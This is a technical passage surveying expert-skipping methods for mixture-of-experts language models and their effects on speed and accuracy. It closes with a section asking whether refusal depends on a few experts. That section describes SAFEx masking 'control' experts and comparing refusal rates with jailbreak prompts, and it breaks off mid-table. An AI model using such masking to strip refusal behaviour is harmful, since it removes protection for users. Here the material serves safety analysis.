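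Truncating every token to the same number of experts removes more gate weight from some tokens than from others. In an invented example, a layer runs four experts per token and renormalises. One token has peaked gate weights (0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05), and another has flat ones (0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22). Truncating to two experts removes 15% of the weight for the peaked token and 46% for the flat one. If the distance in the formula is the same for both, the flat token's output moves about three times as far.

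Lu and colleagues make the decision depend on the weights. Their rule for Mixtral 8x7B skips the second of a token's two experts when

$$w_2 < \beta\, w_1$$

With β = 0.5, the rule skips a second expert whose weight is less than half the first's. To set β, Lu and colleagues run calibration text through the model, record the ratio w₂/w₁ for every token, and use each layer's median as its β. The rule therefore skips the second expert for about half of the calibration tokens, so the model runs 1.5 experts per token on average instead of 2. Steimle and colleagues replace the median with other quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, to skip experts less or more often.

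The thresholds depend on the calibration text. In Mixtral's last layer, β is 0.535 when Lu and colleagues calibrate on web text and 0.346 when they calibrate on mathematics problems. A token with a ratio of 0.45 would lose its second expert under the web-text threshold and keep it under the other. Using the web-text threshold for mathematics would therefore skip well over half of the second experts in that layer, because half of the mathematics tokens have ratios below 0.346 and others fall between the two thresholds. In the first layer, it would skip fewer than half, because the web-text threshold is 0.402 and the mathematics threshold is 0.503.

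For models with larger k, Lu and colleagues assume that the outputs of any two experts are the same distance D apart. In Mixtral, the distances between the outputs of the first and second experts did cluster closely on web text. Under this assumption, the change in the layer's output is at most D times the skipped share of the weight. An engineer who will accept a change of up to βD can therefore keep the smallest number i of top-ranked experts for which

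$$\sum_{m=i+1}^{k} w_m \;\le\; \beta \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m$$

β now limits a share of the total, where in the two-expert rule it limited a ratio. The two versions agree once the number is converted. Skipping a second expert that has less than half the first's weight is the same as skipping one that has less than a third of their combined weight.

Top-p routing keeps experts in order of rank until their combined weight reaches p. If the weights of the selected experts sum to one, this is the same as the extended rule of Lu and colleagues, with p = 1 − β. For example, leaving out at most 20% of the weight means keeping at least 80%. Lu and colleagues use calibration data to set β for each layer, whereas an engineer can pick one p for the whole model.

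Top-p routing was first used to replace top-k in models whose routers were trained for it. In those models, it adds up the softmax values of all the experts, so a token can use more than k of them. Xu and colleagues apply top-p to models that are already trained, and restrict it to the k experts the router has selected. This changes the meaning of p. Suppose the peaked token's softmax values before renormalisation were 0.56, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, and the flat token's were 0.14, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11. Under the original method with p = 0.8, the peaked token would need all four experts to reach 0.8, and the flat token would only have reached 0.50 after its fourth.

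The table applies the rules to the renormalised weights. The second row extends the two-expert rule most directly, by comparing every expert with the first.

| Rule | Peaked token (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | Flat token (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation to k = 2 | First two | First two |
| Ratio to the first expert, β = 0.5 | First only | All four |
| Extended rule of Lu and colleagues, β = 0.2 | First two | All four |
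| Top-p, p = 0.8 | First two | All four |

Rules based on weights save computation on peaked tokens but not on the flat token. Their overall savings depend on how many tokens of each kind the users' requests contain.

None of these rules would remove H, the hypothetical expert for harmful requests that pruning could delete. A skipping rule uses the current token's gate weights, and an expert with a weight of 0.5 ranks first or ties for first, so all four rules would run it. The experts at risk are lower-ranked ones that contribute to a refusal. If the peaked token belonged to a harmful request and the fourth expert's output mattered to the refusal, every rule in the table would still skip that expert.

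### Adding the similarity between experts

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DiEP*, drop the assumption that all experts are equally far apart. DiEP is mainly a pruning method, but it includes a skipping rule that raises the threshold of Lu and colleagues when the two selected experts resemble each other and lowers it when they do not:

$$w_2 < \gamma_1\,\gamma_2\, w_1,\qquad \gamma_2=\frac{\rho(1,2)}{\bar\rho}$$

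Here γ₁ is the median ratio from calibration data, as before. ρ(1,2) is the similarity between the two experts' outputs, and ρ̄ is the average similarity between experts in that layer.

Suppose a token's two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a ratio of 0.67, and that γ₁ is 0.5 and ρ̄ is 0.4. If the experts' similarity is 0.6, γ₂ is 1.5 and the threshold rises to 0.75, so the rule skips the second expert. If their similarity is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.25 and both run. Lu and colleagues' rule would run both experts in either case.

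The measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Diversifying the Expert Knowledge for Task-Agnostic Pruning in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes it as a measure of how similarly two experts transform the same batch of inputs. On samples of web text, four of the eight experts in Mixtral's first layer had similarities above 0.7 with one another. *ITC-MoE* (2026) gives the linear version. Let X_i be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number in expert i's output, after subtracting each column's average. Then

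$$\mathrm{CKA}(i,j)=\frac{\lVert X_i^{\top}X_j\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_i^{\top}X_i\rVert_F\,\lVert X_j^{\top}X_j\rVert_F}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when inputs that produce similar outputs from one expert also produce similar outputs from the other.

The formula at the start of this section depends on the distance between experts' outputs, and high CKA does not guarantee a small distance because CKA ignores scale and sign. If one expert's outputs are always three times another's, their CKA is 1. It is also 1 if one expert always produces the exact opposite of the other's output, even though replacing one with the other would cause a very large error.

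Bai and colleagues define the rule for two experts per token. Steimle and colleagues extend it to larger k by comparing each selected expert with the first. They had to rebuild the similarity factor from the paper because the published code omits it. The extended rule can skip the second-ranked expert and run the third if the second is a near copy of the first, which the rules in the table never do. Calibration for Qwen3-30B takes about half an hour on one A100 graphics card, roughly as long as for Lu and colleagues' rule, even though a layer with 128 experts has 8,128 pairs to compare.

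### Adding the importance of the layer

A change of a given size may matter in one layer and have little effect in another. In *MoDES*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran fewer experts per token in different parts of Kimi-VL, a model that takes text, images and video, and found that cuts in the early layers did the most harm. They suggest that later layers amplify an early error. A rule that compares experts only within one layer can't account for these differences between layers.

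MoDES gives each selected expert a score, the product of its softmax value π_i and the importance α of layer l:

$$s_i = \alpha^{(l)}\,\pi_i,\qquad \alpha^{(l)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_j\,\Vert\,P_j^{(l)}\big)$$

(This α is unrelated to the skipped share of the gate mass.) To measure it, Huang and colleagues run N calibration examples through the original model, then again with all the experts in layer l skipped. P_j and P_j^(l) are the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs for example j in the first and second runs. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P_j^(l) departs from P_j and is zero when they are identical.

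MoDES skips every expert whose score falls below a threshold, using separate thresholds for text and image tokens. Huang and colleagues chose to use two thresholds after finding that the feed-forward layers change image tokens less than text tokens. Image-token vectors are closer to perpendicular to the layers' weights, so they produce smaller updates.

With a threshold of 0.01, an expert with a softmax value of 0.15 scores 0.015 in a layer of importance 0.10, so it runs. In a layer of importance 0.02, an expert with the same softmax value scores 0.003, and MoDES skips it. Even a first-ranked expert with a softmax value of 0.40 scores only 0.008 there, so it is skipped too. MoDES has no rule that the first-ranked expert must always run, so a token can pass through such a layer without using any routed expert. Of the four dynamic methods that Steimle and colleagues tested, only MoDES allows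 this.

Finding two thresholds together is the slow part. Huang and colleagues consider 100 values for each, which makes 10,000 pairs, and look for the pair that changes the model's predictions least while skipping at least a target share of experts. They assume that raising either threshold never brings the predictions closer to the original model's. For each text threshold, they therefore test only the lowest image threshold that meets the target, which leaves at most 100 pairs and makes the search about 45 times faster. Measuring layer importance and searching for thresholds still took Steimle and colleagues nearly 20 hours on a single A100, while Huang and colleagues report between 20 minutes and just under 4 hours on eight newer H200s.

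The calibration data were 1,024 examples from GQA, a set of questions about images. Layer importance followed much the same pattern on two other datasets, but those also consisted of images or video. A layer that mattered for recognising a harmful request but not for describing a picture would get a low α, and MoDES would then skip its experts freely. The separate text threshold may offset this. Steimle and colleagues set MoDES to run about 1.2 of 8 experts per token on GQA. With the same settings, it ran 7.96 experts per token on text-only mathematics problems.

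*LExI* (2025), by Chitty-Venkata and colleagues, also treats layers differently, setting a separate k for each layer and using it for every token. A model that normally runs eight experts in every layer might run eight in half of its layers and four in the others, for an average of six. Steimle and colleagues class the method as data-free because it sets each k without running sample text through the model. Within any one layer it is truncation, so the peaked and flat tokens would again keep the same number of experts.

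Alloc-MoE, by Xu and colleagues, combines the two kinds of decision. It measures how sensitive each layer is to losing experts, divides a total budget among the layers accordingly, and uses the router's scores to distribute each layer's share among the tokens.

### Estimating an expert's contribution from its weights

REAP measures the size of an expert's output on calibration text. A skipping method can't do that for the current token, but ACE estimates the size from the expert's parameters. An expert in most current models consists of three matrices. It multiplies the token's vector x by two of them, W_a and W_b, passes the first result through a smooth function called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and then applies the third matrix, W_c:

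$$f(x)=\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_a)\odot xW_b\big)\,W_c$$

SiLU never increases a number's absolute value, so the output's length is at most ‖x‖² times the product of the three matrices' norms, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. An expert with three large matrices can produce a large output, but one very small matrix is enough to keep the output small.

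ACE turns this into a general estimate of strength. It first multiplies the matrices by the fixed scaling factors that the model applies to vectors entering the layer. It then multiplies the Frobenius norm of W_b by that of W_aW_c, multiplies the norm of W_a by that of W_bW_c, and takes the geometric mean of the two results. Finally, it divides by the layer's average, so stronger experts score above 1 and weaker ones below 1.

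An expert that is weak in general may still respond strongly to the kind of token it usually receives, so ACE adds a second estimate. The router stores one vector for each expert and scores a token by how well the token's vector aligns with it. ACE subtracts the average of these router vectors from the expert's own, rescales the result to a standard length, and feeds it to the expert as if it were a typical token. The second estimate is the ratio of the output's length to the input's, again divided by the layer's average. The method assumes that token vectors vary about equally in all directions, which may not be true of real tokens.

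Engineers compute both numbers once and store them. For each token, ACE multiplies them by the gate weights and converts the products into shares that add up to one. It skips an expert if the larger of its two shares is below a threshold. The table shows this for the flat token, with invented strengths.

| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Fourth expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
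| General strength | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Strength on a typical token | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share by general strength | 37% | 17% | 16% | 29% |
| Share by strength on a typical token | 28% | 39% | 12% | 22% |
| Larger share | 37% | 39% | 16% | 29% |

With a threshold of 20%, ACE skips the third expert and runs the fourth, although the fourth has the lowest gate weight. It keeps the second expert because that expert is strong on a typical token, even though it looks weak in general. ACE always keeps the first-ranked expert, and it renormalises the weights of the experts it runs.

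The second estimate adds little accuracy. When Xu and colleagues skipped half of the selected experts in Qwen3-30B, average accuracy was 74.1% with the general estimate alone and 74.3% with both. Like REAP, both estimates leave out the direction of an expert's output.

ACE's threshold comes from data, although the method's full name contains the words "calibration-free". To skip half of the experts, Xu and colleagues run unlabelled text through the full model, sort the shares and place the threshold at the midpoint. Experts that the rules protect are left out of the sorting but count towards the total. The strengths do not depend on that text.

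Xu and colleagues argue that a threshold set on one kind of text will work on another, because eight datasets gave similar values. For Qwen3-30B at 50% skipping, the thresholds ranged from 0.105 to 0.111. They did not test this transfer directly, but we can estimate from their figures that the 50% threshold from Wikipedia text would skip about 53% of the experts on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The 10% threshold would skip nearly 16%. So the threshold transfers well for heavy skipping and rather badly for light skipping, at least between these two datasets.

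### Training something to choose

Like all the rules so far, Ada-K (Yue and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it adds a small component to decide how many experts each token gets. This component, which Steimle and colleagues call the allocator, is a linear layer that predicts the number from the token's vector. The router then runs that many of its top-ranked experts. The vector contains more information than the router's scores, so the allocator can in principle give two tokens with identical gate weights different numbers of experts.

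The allocator is trained with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method. During training it tries different numbers of experts, receiving a reward when the model still predicts the next token well and a penalty λ for each expert. A higher λ makes the allocator pick fewer experts, and each value of λ requires a separate training run. Yue and colleagues released no code, so Steimle and colleagues wrote their own version, which trained on up to 10,000 text samples in about two and a half hours.

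Ada-K rewards its allocator according to how well the model predicts the next token. If the training text contains no refusals, training does not reward the allocator for using extra experts on a harmful request. Steimle and colleagues left Ada-K out of their image tests because models that read images are not trained to predict the next image token, so the reward cannot be computed.

Null experts let the router itself decide how many real experts to run for each token. A null expert outputs a vector of zeros and requires no computation. The router scores null experts along with real ones and selects a fixed total, k. If k is four and two of the selected experts are null, only two real experts run. *AdaMoE* (2024) adds null experts to an existing model, raises k to make room for them, and fine-tunes the model with a penalty that controls how often the router selects them on average. The router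 can still select many null experts for one token and none for another.

*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to models that have already been through post-training, the stage that includes refusal training. Its method, ZEDA, keeps the router's parameters for the real experts and adds new ones for the null experts. The altered model then learns to imitate the original in two stages. In the second, on-policy distillation, the altered model writes its own answers and is corrected using the original's token probabilities. The paper also considers an expert that returns its input unchanged, which would take as little compute as a null expert, but reports that this gives the layer's output the wrong scale and direction.

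Imitating the original model should preserve more of its behaviour than training on new text, because the original's answers are the target. It preserves refusals only if the training prompts include requests that the original refuses.

*MoE-PHDS* (2025) uses a simpler method and trains the model to tolerate truncation. It fine-tunes one model at several values of k, so whoever runs it can choose among them without loading a different version. Every token gets the same k, without an allocator or null expert.

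## How much time does skipping save, and at what cost in accuracy?

Running six experts per token instead of eight removes a quarter of the routed experts' computation, but the time saved depends mostly on how many requests the server processes together. The saving is noticeable in a batch of eight requests but usually close to nothing in a batch of 128. Accuracy changes little until about a third of the selected experts are skipped, then falls quickly, especially on tasks that require long answers.

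### Reading experts from memory

A decode step fetches an expert's parameters from memory once, however many tokens use that expert. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, therefore model the time that a mixture-of-experts layer takes as

$$bT + aBk$$

B is the batch size, which during decode is the number of tokens in the step. Each token uses k experts, so the layer performs Bk expert computations, each taking time a. T is the number of experts that at least one token uses, and b is the time to fetch one of them.

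At moderate batch sizes, fetching takes most of the time. An expert keeps the graphics processor's arithmetic units busy only if roughly 100 tokens use it in the same step. In Qwen3-30B, each expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens on average, so the batch would need about 1,600 tokens before arithmetic became the bottleneck. Oncescu and colleagues timed that model's layers and found that the average time rose almost exactly linearly with T.

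To predict T, suppose that every token selects its k experts at random from the N in the layer, independently of the other tokens. One token then misses a given expert with probability 1 − k/N, and all B tokens miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^B. The expected number of distinct experts is therefore

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{B}\right)$$

*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer and a k of 8. The table shows what lowering k to 6 would do in such a layer.

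| Batch size | Experts read, k = 8 | Experts read, k = 6 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 57 | 44 | 23% |
| 32 | 163 | 136 | 17% |
| 128 | 252 | 244 | 3% |

Real routers use some experts more than others, and requests on similar subjects tend to use the same ones, so the formula usually overestimates how many experts a batch uses. For Qwen3-30B at a batch size of 16, it predicts 82 of 128 experts. Oncescu and colleagues measured an average of 48.8, although some of their batches held fewer than 16 requests. For DeepSeek-R1 at a batch size of 8, the formula predicts 57 experts, and Vankov and colleagues counted 50.7. Because real batches leave more experts unused than the formula predicts, skipping probably still saves some time at somewhat larger batch sizes than the table suggests.

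### Measured speeds

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues timed six models in vLLM on one RTX A6000 graphics card, keeping about two thirds of the selected experts. Decoding was 15 to 28% faster (13 to 22% less time) at a batch size of 8. At a batch size of 128, four of the six models were at most 5% faster.

In all six models, the gain was largest at a batch size of 8, whereas the table above implies a peak at 1. Shared experts explain part of the difference. Qwen1.5-MoE's shared expert is as wide as four routed experts, and the layer reads it at every step. For a single request, lowering k from 4 to 3 therefore cuts the reading from the equivalent of eight experts to seven, or by 12.5%. With eight requests, the formula gives a cut from about 29 to 24, or 18%, and with 32 requests the cut is only 9%. Software overhead can also hide the gain for a single request. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only 13%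 of the processor time saved at batch size 1 showed up as faster decoding, compared with 93% at batch size 8.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, timed four models at a batch size of 4, keeping 60 to 75% of the selected experts. Decoding was 18 to 65% faster in vLLM and 44 to 73% faster in Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library that runs each expert as a separate operation. Skipping therefore looks more valuable when the software is less efficient. Prefill in vLLM was 15 to 25% faster. A long prompt uses nearly every expert even with skipping, so the prefill gain comes from doing less arithmetic.

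Even extreme skipping leaves most of the running time in place. Steimle and colleagues lowered k from 8 to 1 in Qwen3-30B on an A100 graphics card. Output rose 22% for a single request, from 111 to 135 tokens per second, and 39% with 256 requests at once, from about 1,900 to 2,650. These gains are small for an eightfold cut in expert computation because attention and the rest of the model still have to run. The gain at a batch size of 256 isn't directly comparable with the timings at 128, which came from a far milder cut and measured decode alone.

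### Sharing experts across a batch

If the time depends on how many distinct experts the server reads for the whole batch, it can save time by making requests share experts. *Lynx* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea. According to Vankov and colleagues, Lynx counts how many tokens in the batch selected each expert and drops a fixed number of the least selected. This risks dropping an expert that was the first choice for one of the few tokens that selected it.

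Opportunistic Expert Activation avoids this by guaranteeing each token its k₀ highest-ranked experts and loading only those experts. It then fills each token's remaining places, up to the usual k, with that token's highest-ranked experts among those already loaded for other tokens.

Suppose k is 4 and k₀ is 2, and the router's top four experts, in order, are A, B, C, D for one token and C, E, A, F for another. Ordinary routing would load all six experts. The new method loads only each token's top two, A, B, C and E, which is two fewer. The first token still uses four experts, because it runs A and B along with C and E, which are already loaded for the other token. E replaces D.

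With k₀ set to 3 in Qwen3-30B and batches of up to 16 requests, the average number of experts read fell from 48.8 to 25.1, and the mixture-of-experts layers took 39% less time. Accuracy held up far better than under truncation to three experts:

| Test | Original, k = 8 | Truncation to 3 | Opportunistic, k₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 80.4% | 51.2% | 80.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60.2% | 45.7% | 58.6% |
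| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.1% | 37.4% | 61.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.8% | 91.1% | 93.5% |

On the larger Qwen3-235B, a k₀ of 5 cut the layers' time by 15%. Oncescu and colleagues summarise both models' results as showing no statistically significant loss, but the larger model's score on their programming test fell from 68.5% to 66.1%, which they elsewhere describe as a slight decline.

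XShare adds up the router's scores over the whole batch and keeps the experts with the highest totals, along with each token's top-scoring expert or top few. Each token then uses its usual number of experts from that set. Vankov and colleagues tested it on GPT-OSS-120B, which runs 4 of 128 experts per token, at a batch size of 16. Keeping each token's top-scoring expert and 24 more experts per layer raised throughput by 7 to 13%, and accuracy on three tests fell by about one point or less. Keeping only the top-scoring experts raised throughput by about 50% but lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by 10.8 points.

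The method also works with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one step. With three proposed tokens, each request puts four tokens through the large model, so the model reads as many experts for eight requests as for an ordinary batch of 32. Tokens from the same request tend to use similar experts, and a version of XShare that exploits this raised output by 13 to 14% on the three main tests. But the fastest setting lost 5.6 points on a test of reasoning over long documents. A setting that allowed slightly more experts lost only 0.4 points and still raised output by 8 to 10%.

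XShare's most striking figure is doubtful. Vankov and colleagues report that, at a batch size of 16, their method cuts the number of experts DeepSeek-R1 reads by 73%, from 160.4 to 43.4. But 16 tokens with eight experts each can select at most 128 distinct experts in a decode step, so either the batch size or the count must be wrong. At a batch size of 8, they report a drop from 50.7 to 33.2 with one point of accuracy lost, and this result doesn't have the same problem.

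Under all these methods, the experts that process a user's prompt depend on what other users ask at the same moment, so the same prompt can receive different answers on two occasions. Under Opportunistic Expert Activation, a request processed alone gets only its k₀ guaranteed experts, because there are no other tokens to share experts with. With k₀ set to 3, that user would be running the truncated model that scored 51.2% on AIME, while a user in a full batch would have one that scores 80.0%. A test that sends requests one at a time would therefore measure a different model from the one most users get.

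### Dynamic skipping against truncation

Steimle and colleagues tested whether the more elaborate skipping rules preserve more accuracy than truncation when both run the same average number of experts. They compared four dynamic methods: the weight-based rule of Lu and colleagues, DiEP's rule, MoDES and Ada-K. For each, they counted how many experts actually ran per token and layer during the test, and compared its accuracy with that of truncation at the same average. They also varied each method's settings from light to heavy skipping, whereas the original papers mostly report a single setting.

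The text models were Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 26B, both with a k of 8. They answered multiple-choice questions on common sense (HellaSwag) and school science (ARC-Challenge), and wrote their own answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The calibration data mixed English, Chinese, code and mathematics, as a company might choose if it couldn't predict its users' requests.

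No method consistently beat truncation. Lu and colleagues' rule roughly matched it, with occasional small gains, while DiEP and MoDES mostly did worse. The largest advantage over truncation was about 2.6 percentage points, at settings where the model had already lost 50 to 65% of its original performance and was too degraded to be useful. With 2.5 or fewer experts per token, even the best version of Gemma 4 26B scored below Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model without experts.

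Calibrating on each test's own training questions helped DiEP and Ada-K considerably but did not put them ahead. The comparison also favours the dynamic methods because it counts experts and ignores the time spent deciding which to run. Tokens that use different numbers of experts are also harder to batch efficiently. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that, at a batch size of 8, a weight-ratio rule and top-p routing both decoded more slowly than truncation, even though all three kept about the same number of experts per generated token.

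Heavy skipping damaged written answers far more abruptly than multiple-choice ones. As the number of experts fell, multiple-choice scores declined smoothly towards random guessing. GSM8K scores stayed fairly high and then collapsed, below about two experts per token in Qwen3-30B and below three in Gemma 4, where some methods failed even at four. Part of this collapse may be due to format, because the scoring gave no credit for a correct number in the wrong form, but HumanEval scores followed a similar pattern. An engineer who checked only multiple-choice scores could choose a setting at which the model can no longer finish a calculation.

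Steimle and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-30B on six tests that involve reading charts, documents and photographs. MoDES clearly beat truncation that kept the same number of experts for every token, but it did not clearly beat truncation that set separate numbers for text and image tokens. Keeping eight experts for text tokens and one for image tokens lowered performance by about 4% from the original. This setting ran only 1.08 experts per token on average, because most of the tokens came from images. Cutting both kinds of token to one expert lowered performance by more than 30%. MoDES scored higher on one part of one test, and it can average fewer than one expert per token without skipping every image token's experts.

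The amount of skipping was also hard to control. The MoDES setting that ran 1.2 experts per token on its calibration data ran only 0.58 on the image tests and nearly all eight on text-only mathematics, so the calibrated figure did not reliably predict the amount of work on other data. Truncation, by contrast, always runs the number of experts set in the configuration.

Steimle and colleagues came close to the published figures with their own versions of the methods, so these findings don't mean that the original papers reported false results. On Mixtral, for example, they measured a relative loss of 5.3% for the rule of Lu and colleagues, compared with 7.4% in the original paper, and their scores for MoDES on a text-reading test were within 0.6 points of the published ones. MoDES does remove over 80% of the active experts with little loss of accuracy, as its paper reports, but a fixed limit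 on image tokens does the same without any calibration.

The two-part method in *Ban&Pick* (2025) made Qwen3 models 1.25 times as fast while improving their scores by 1.41% on average, but the improvement came from the part that doesn't skip experts to save time. That part, Pick, changes the routing and improved scores by 2.83% on its own. Adding Ban, the skipping part, halved that improvement.

### Keeping two thirds

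Chen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on truncation, from a study of twelve models. In nine of them, each from a different family, they lowered k step by step and ran eleven tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Keeping two thirds of the selected experts, rounded up, preserved 98.8% of the original performance on average. For a model with a k of 8, this means keeping six experts, as Steimle and colleagues recommend for text. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found small accuracy losses at this setting, at most 1.8 points on MMLU and 3.5 on GSM8K across eight models. None of Chen and colleagues' eleven tests measures refusal, which weakens in some models at this setting.

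The share of experts kept matters more than their number. GPT-OSS-20B normally runs four experts per token, and Qwen3-30B runs eight. With only two, GPT-OSS-20B retained 96.3% of its performance in mathematics and programming, while Qwen3-30B retained 13.5%. With one expert, a quarter of its usual number, GPT-OSS-20B retained 6.0%.

Chen and colleagues also compared truncation with four dynamic rules on four models. The table gives the average score over all eleven tests, with the best of the four rules in the last column.

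| Model | Experts kept | Original | Truncation | Best dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 5 of 8 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 of 8 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 6 of 10 | 72.8 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4 of 10 | 72.8 | 68.4 | 71.1 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 2 of 6 | 59.5 | 39.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 67.2 |
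| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 4 | 66.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 |

With light skipping, the dynamic rules offer no worthwhile gain over truncation, which agrees with Steimle and colleagues. With heavier skipping, the best dynamic rule beats truncation by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and most of these models are still useful at that level. Qwen3-Next-80B, for instance, recovers more than half of the accuracy it lost to truncation. This result may differ from the earlier comparison because Steimle and colleagues did not test Ban, the best rule in three of the four wins with heavier skipping. Ban combines the router's scores with a measurement of how sensitive each layer is to losing experts.

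The margins somewhat overstate the advantage of the dynamic rules. Chen and colleagues picked the best of four rules using the same scores they reported, which favours a rule that scored well by chance. They also let a rule exceed the target number of experts by up to 10%. On Qwen3-Next-80B, Ban ran about 4.2 experts per token, while truncation ran 4. Judging by how much truncation improves between four and six experts, this difference accounts for about 0.6 of the 2.7 points. I think a real advantage of one or two points probably remains, but an engineer would have to weigh it against slower and less predictable processing.

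Two studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate heavy skipping better. In the twelve-model study, Qwen3-235B kept 76.7% of its performance on four hard tests when it ran three experts per token, and Qwen3-30B kept 62.3%, which suggests that larger models are more robust. Oncescu and colleagues found the opposite with the same number of experts. On programming, Qwen3-235B fell from 68.5% to 5.7%, whereas Qwen3-30B fell from 62.1% to 37.4%. They reduced the experts only during decode and apparently used a different version of the larger model, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal.

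### Rescaling the remaining experts

Apart from removing experts, truncation may reduce accuracy by giving the remaining ones more weight than they had in training. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, point out that this happens when k is lowered in a model that renormalises. In Qwen3.6-35B, the eight selected experts receive only 18% of the softmax total on average, because the router spreads its scores over 256 experts. Renormalisation multiplies their weights by about 5.5, and the multiplier grows when fewer experts are selected.

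Suppose that a token's eight selected experts have softmax values that sum to 0.18, of which the top four account for 0.12, and that the first expert's value is 0.04. Its gate weight is normally 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. After truncation to four experts, the weight becomes 0.04/0.12, or 0.33, so this expert contributes half as much again. The correction is to run k₁ experts but divide by the sum for the top k₂:

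$$w_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in T_{k_2}}p_j}\qquad\text{for } i\in T_{k_1}$$

Here p_i is expert i's softmax value, and T_k is the set of the k highest-scoring experts. With k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 8, the first expert keeps its original weight of 0.22. The router has already computed all the scores, so the change takes practically no time.

| Qwen3.6-35B | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original, eight experts | 81.65% | 95.0% |
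| Four experts, usual renormalisation | 77.00% | 88.4% |
| Four experts, k₂ = 16 | 81.30% | 94.4% |

With the correction, Chen and Yao could no longer detect a loss on either test. Without it, 10.4% of the GSM8K answers reached the length limit before giving a result, compared with 2.8% for the original model and 1.4% with the correction. Qwen3.5-397B showed the same pattern when they cut its active experts from ten to five per token. Its MMLU loss was 2.10 points with the usual renormalisation and 0.55 with k₂ = 10. Halving the active experts in the smaller model removes about 17% of its total computation per token, but Chen and Yao did not measure the effect on speed.

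The explanation is incomplete. If the only problem were that the weights are larger than in training, restoring their trained size with k₂ = 8 should have worked best in the smaller model, but this setting still lost 3.10 points on MMLU. Setting k₂ to 16 shrinks the weights below their trained size, and it is not obvious why that helps. When the model ran six experts, perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was best at k₂ = 8, but MMLU was best at k₂ = 16, so an engineer who relied on perplexity would have chosen the wrong setting. Both models also come from the same family, and in a preliminary test on Gemma 4 26B, a simpler version of the correction recovered less than half of the loss.

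If the effect holds more widely, published results exaggerate the accuracy lost to truncation. Chen and colleagues rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one in all their runs, so some of the steep decline at low k may come from the rescaling. The correction could also change how truncation compares with the dynamic rules, because Chen and colleagues applied it to neither.

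## Is refusal concentrated in a few experts?

Expert H in the earlier examples, which the router uses mainly for harmful requests, is hypothetical. Several teams have looked for real experts like it, and one reports that refusal in a model with 6,144 experts relies heavily on 12 of them.

Discussions of this question often conflate three claims that need separate experiments. The first is that harmful prompts activate particular experts, and counting which experts run can support only this claim. The second is that those experts cause refusal. To show this, researchers have to disable or alter them and see whether the model's refusals change. The third is that ordinary pruning would remove those experts. To show this, researchers have to compute the experts' importance scores on ordinary calibration data.

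### Disabling 12 of 6,144 experts

*SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of tokens for which the router selects each expert, including the tokens of the model's own answer. It compared these shares across three sets of prompts: plain harmful requests, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless requests.

They then sorted the most-used experts into two groups. They inferred that experts ranking high on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks identify harmful content, because both sets contain it. They inferred that experts ranking high only on the plain requests control the response, because the model refuses most plain requests but answers many jailbreaks.

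A ranking of experts from a single sample of prompts could depend on which prompts were in it. Lai and colleagues therefore draw several samples, list the most-used experts in each, and keep only those that appear on every list. If each list held the top 200 experts, one that ranked 150th in nine samples and 210th in the tenth would be excluded.

This check makes the lists more reliable, but it does not show that the labels are right. Neither definition uses harmless prompts, so an expert that runs on almost any text would count as an identifier of harmful content. Lai and colleagues also found that routing on harmless prompts resembles routing on plain harmful ones. A "control" expert might therefore handle ordinary questions and run less often on the unusual wording of a jailbreak. It might also process the words of an apology after the model has begun to refuse.

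To test the identification experts, the team trained a simple classifier on each expert's output to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These classifiers did better than classifiers trained on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. The identification experts' outputs therefore contain information about whether a prompt is harmful, but the model may not use it when it refuses.

Lai and colleagues tested the control experts more directly by masking them, so that the router could no longer select them, as if they had been pruned. The last column of the table shows the refusal rate when the requests were rewritten as jailbreaks and no experts were masked.

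| Model | Masked experts | Routed experts in total | Refusal before | Refusal after masking | Refusal under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
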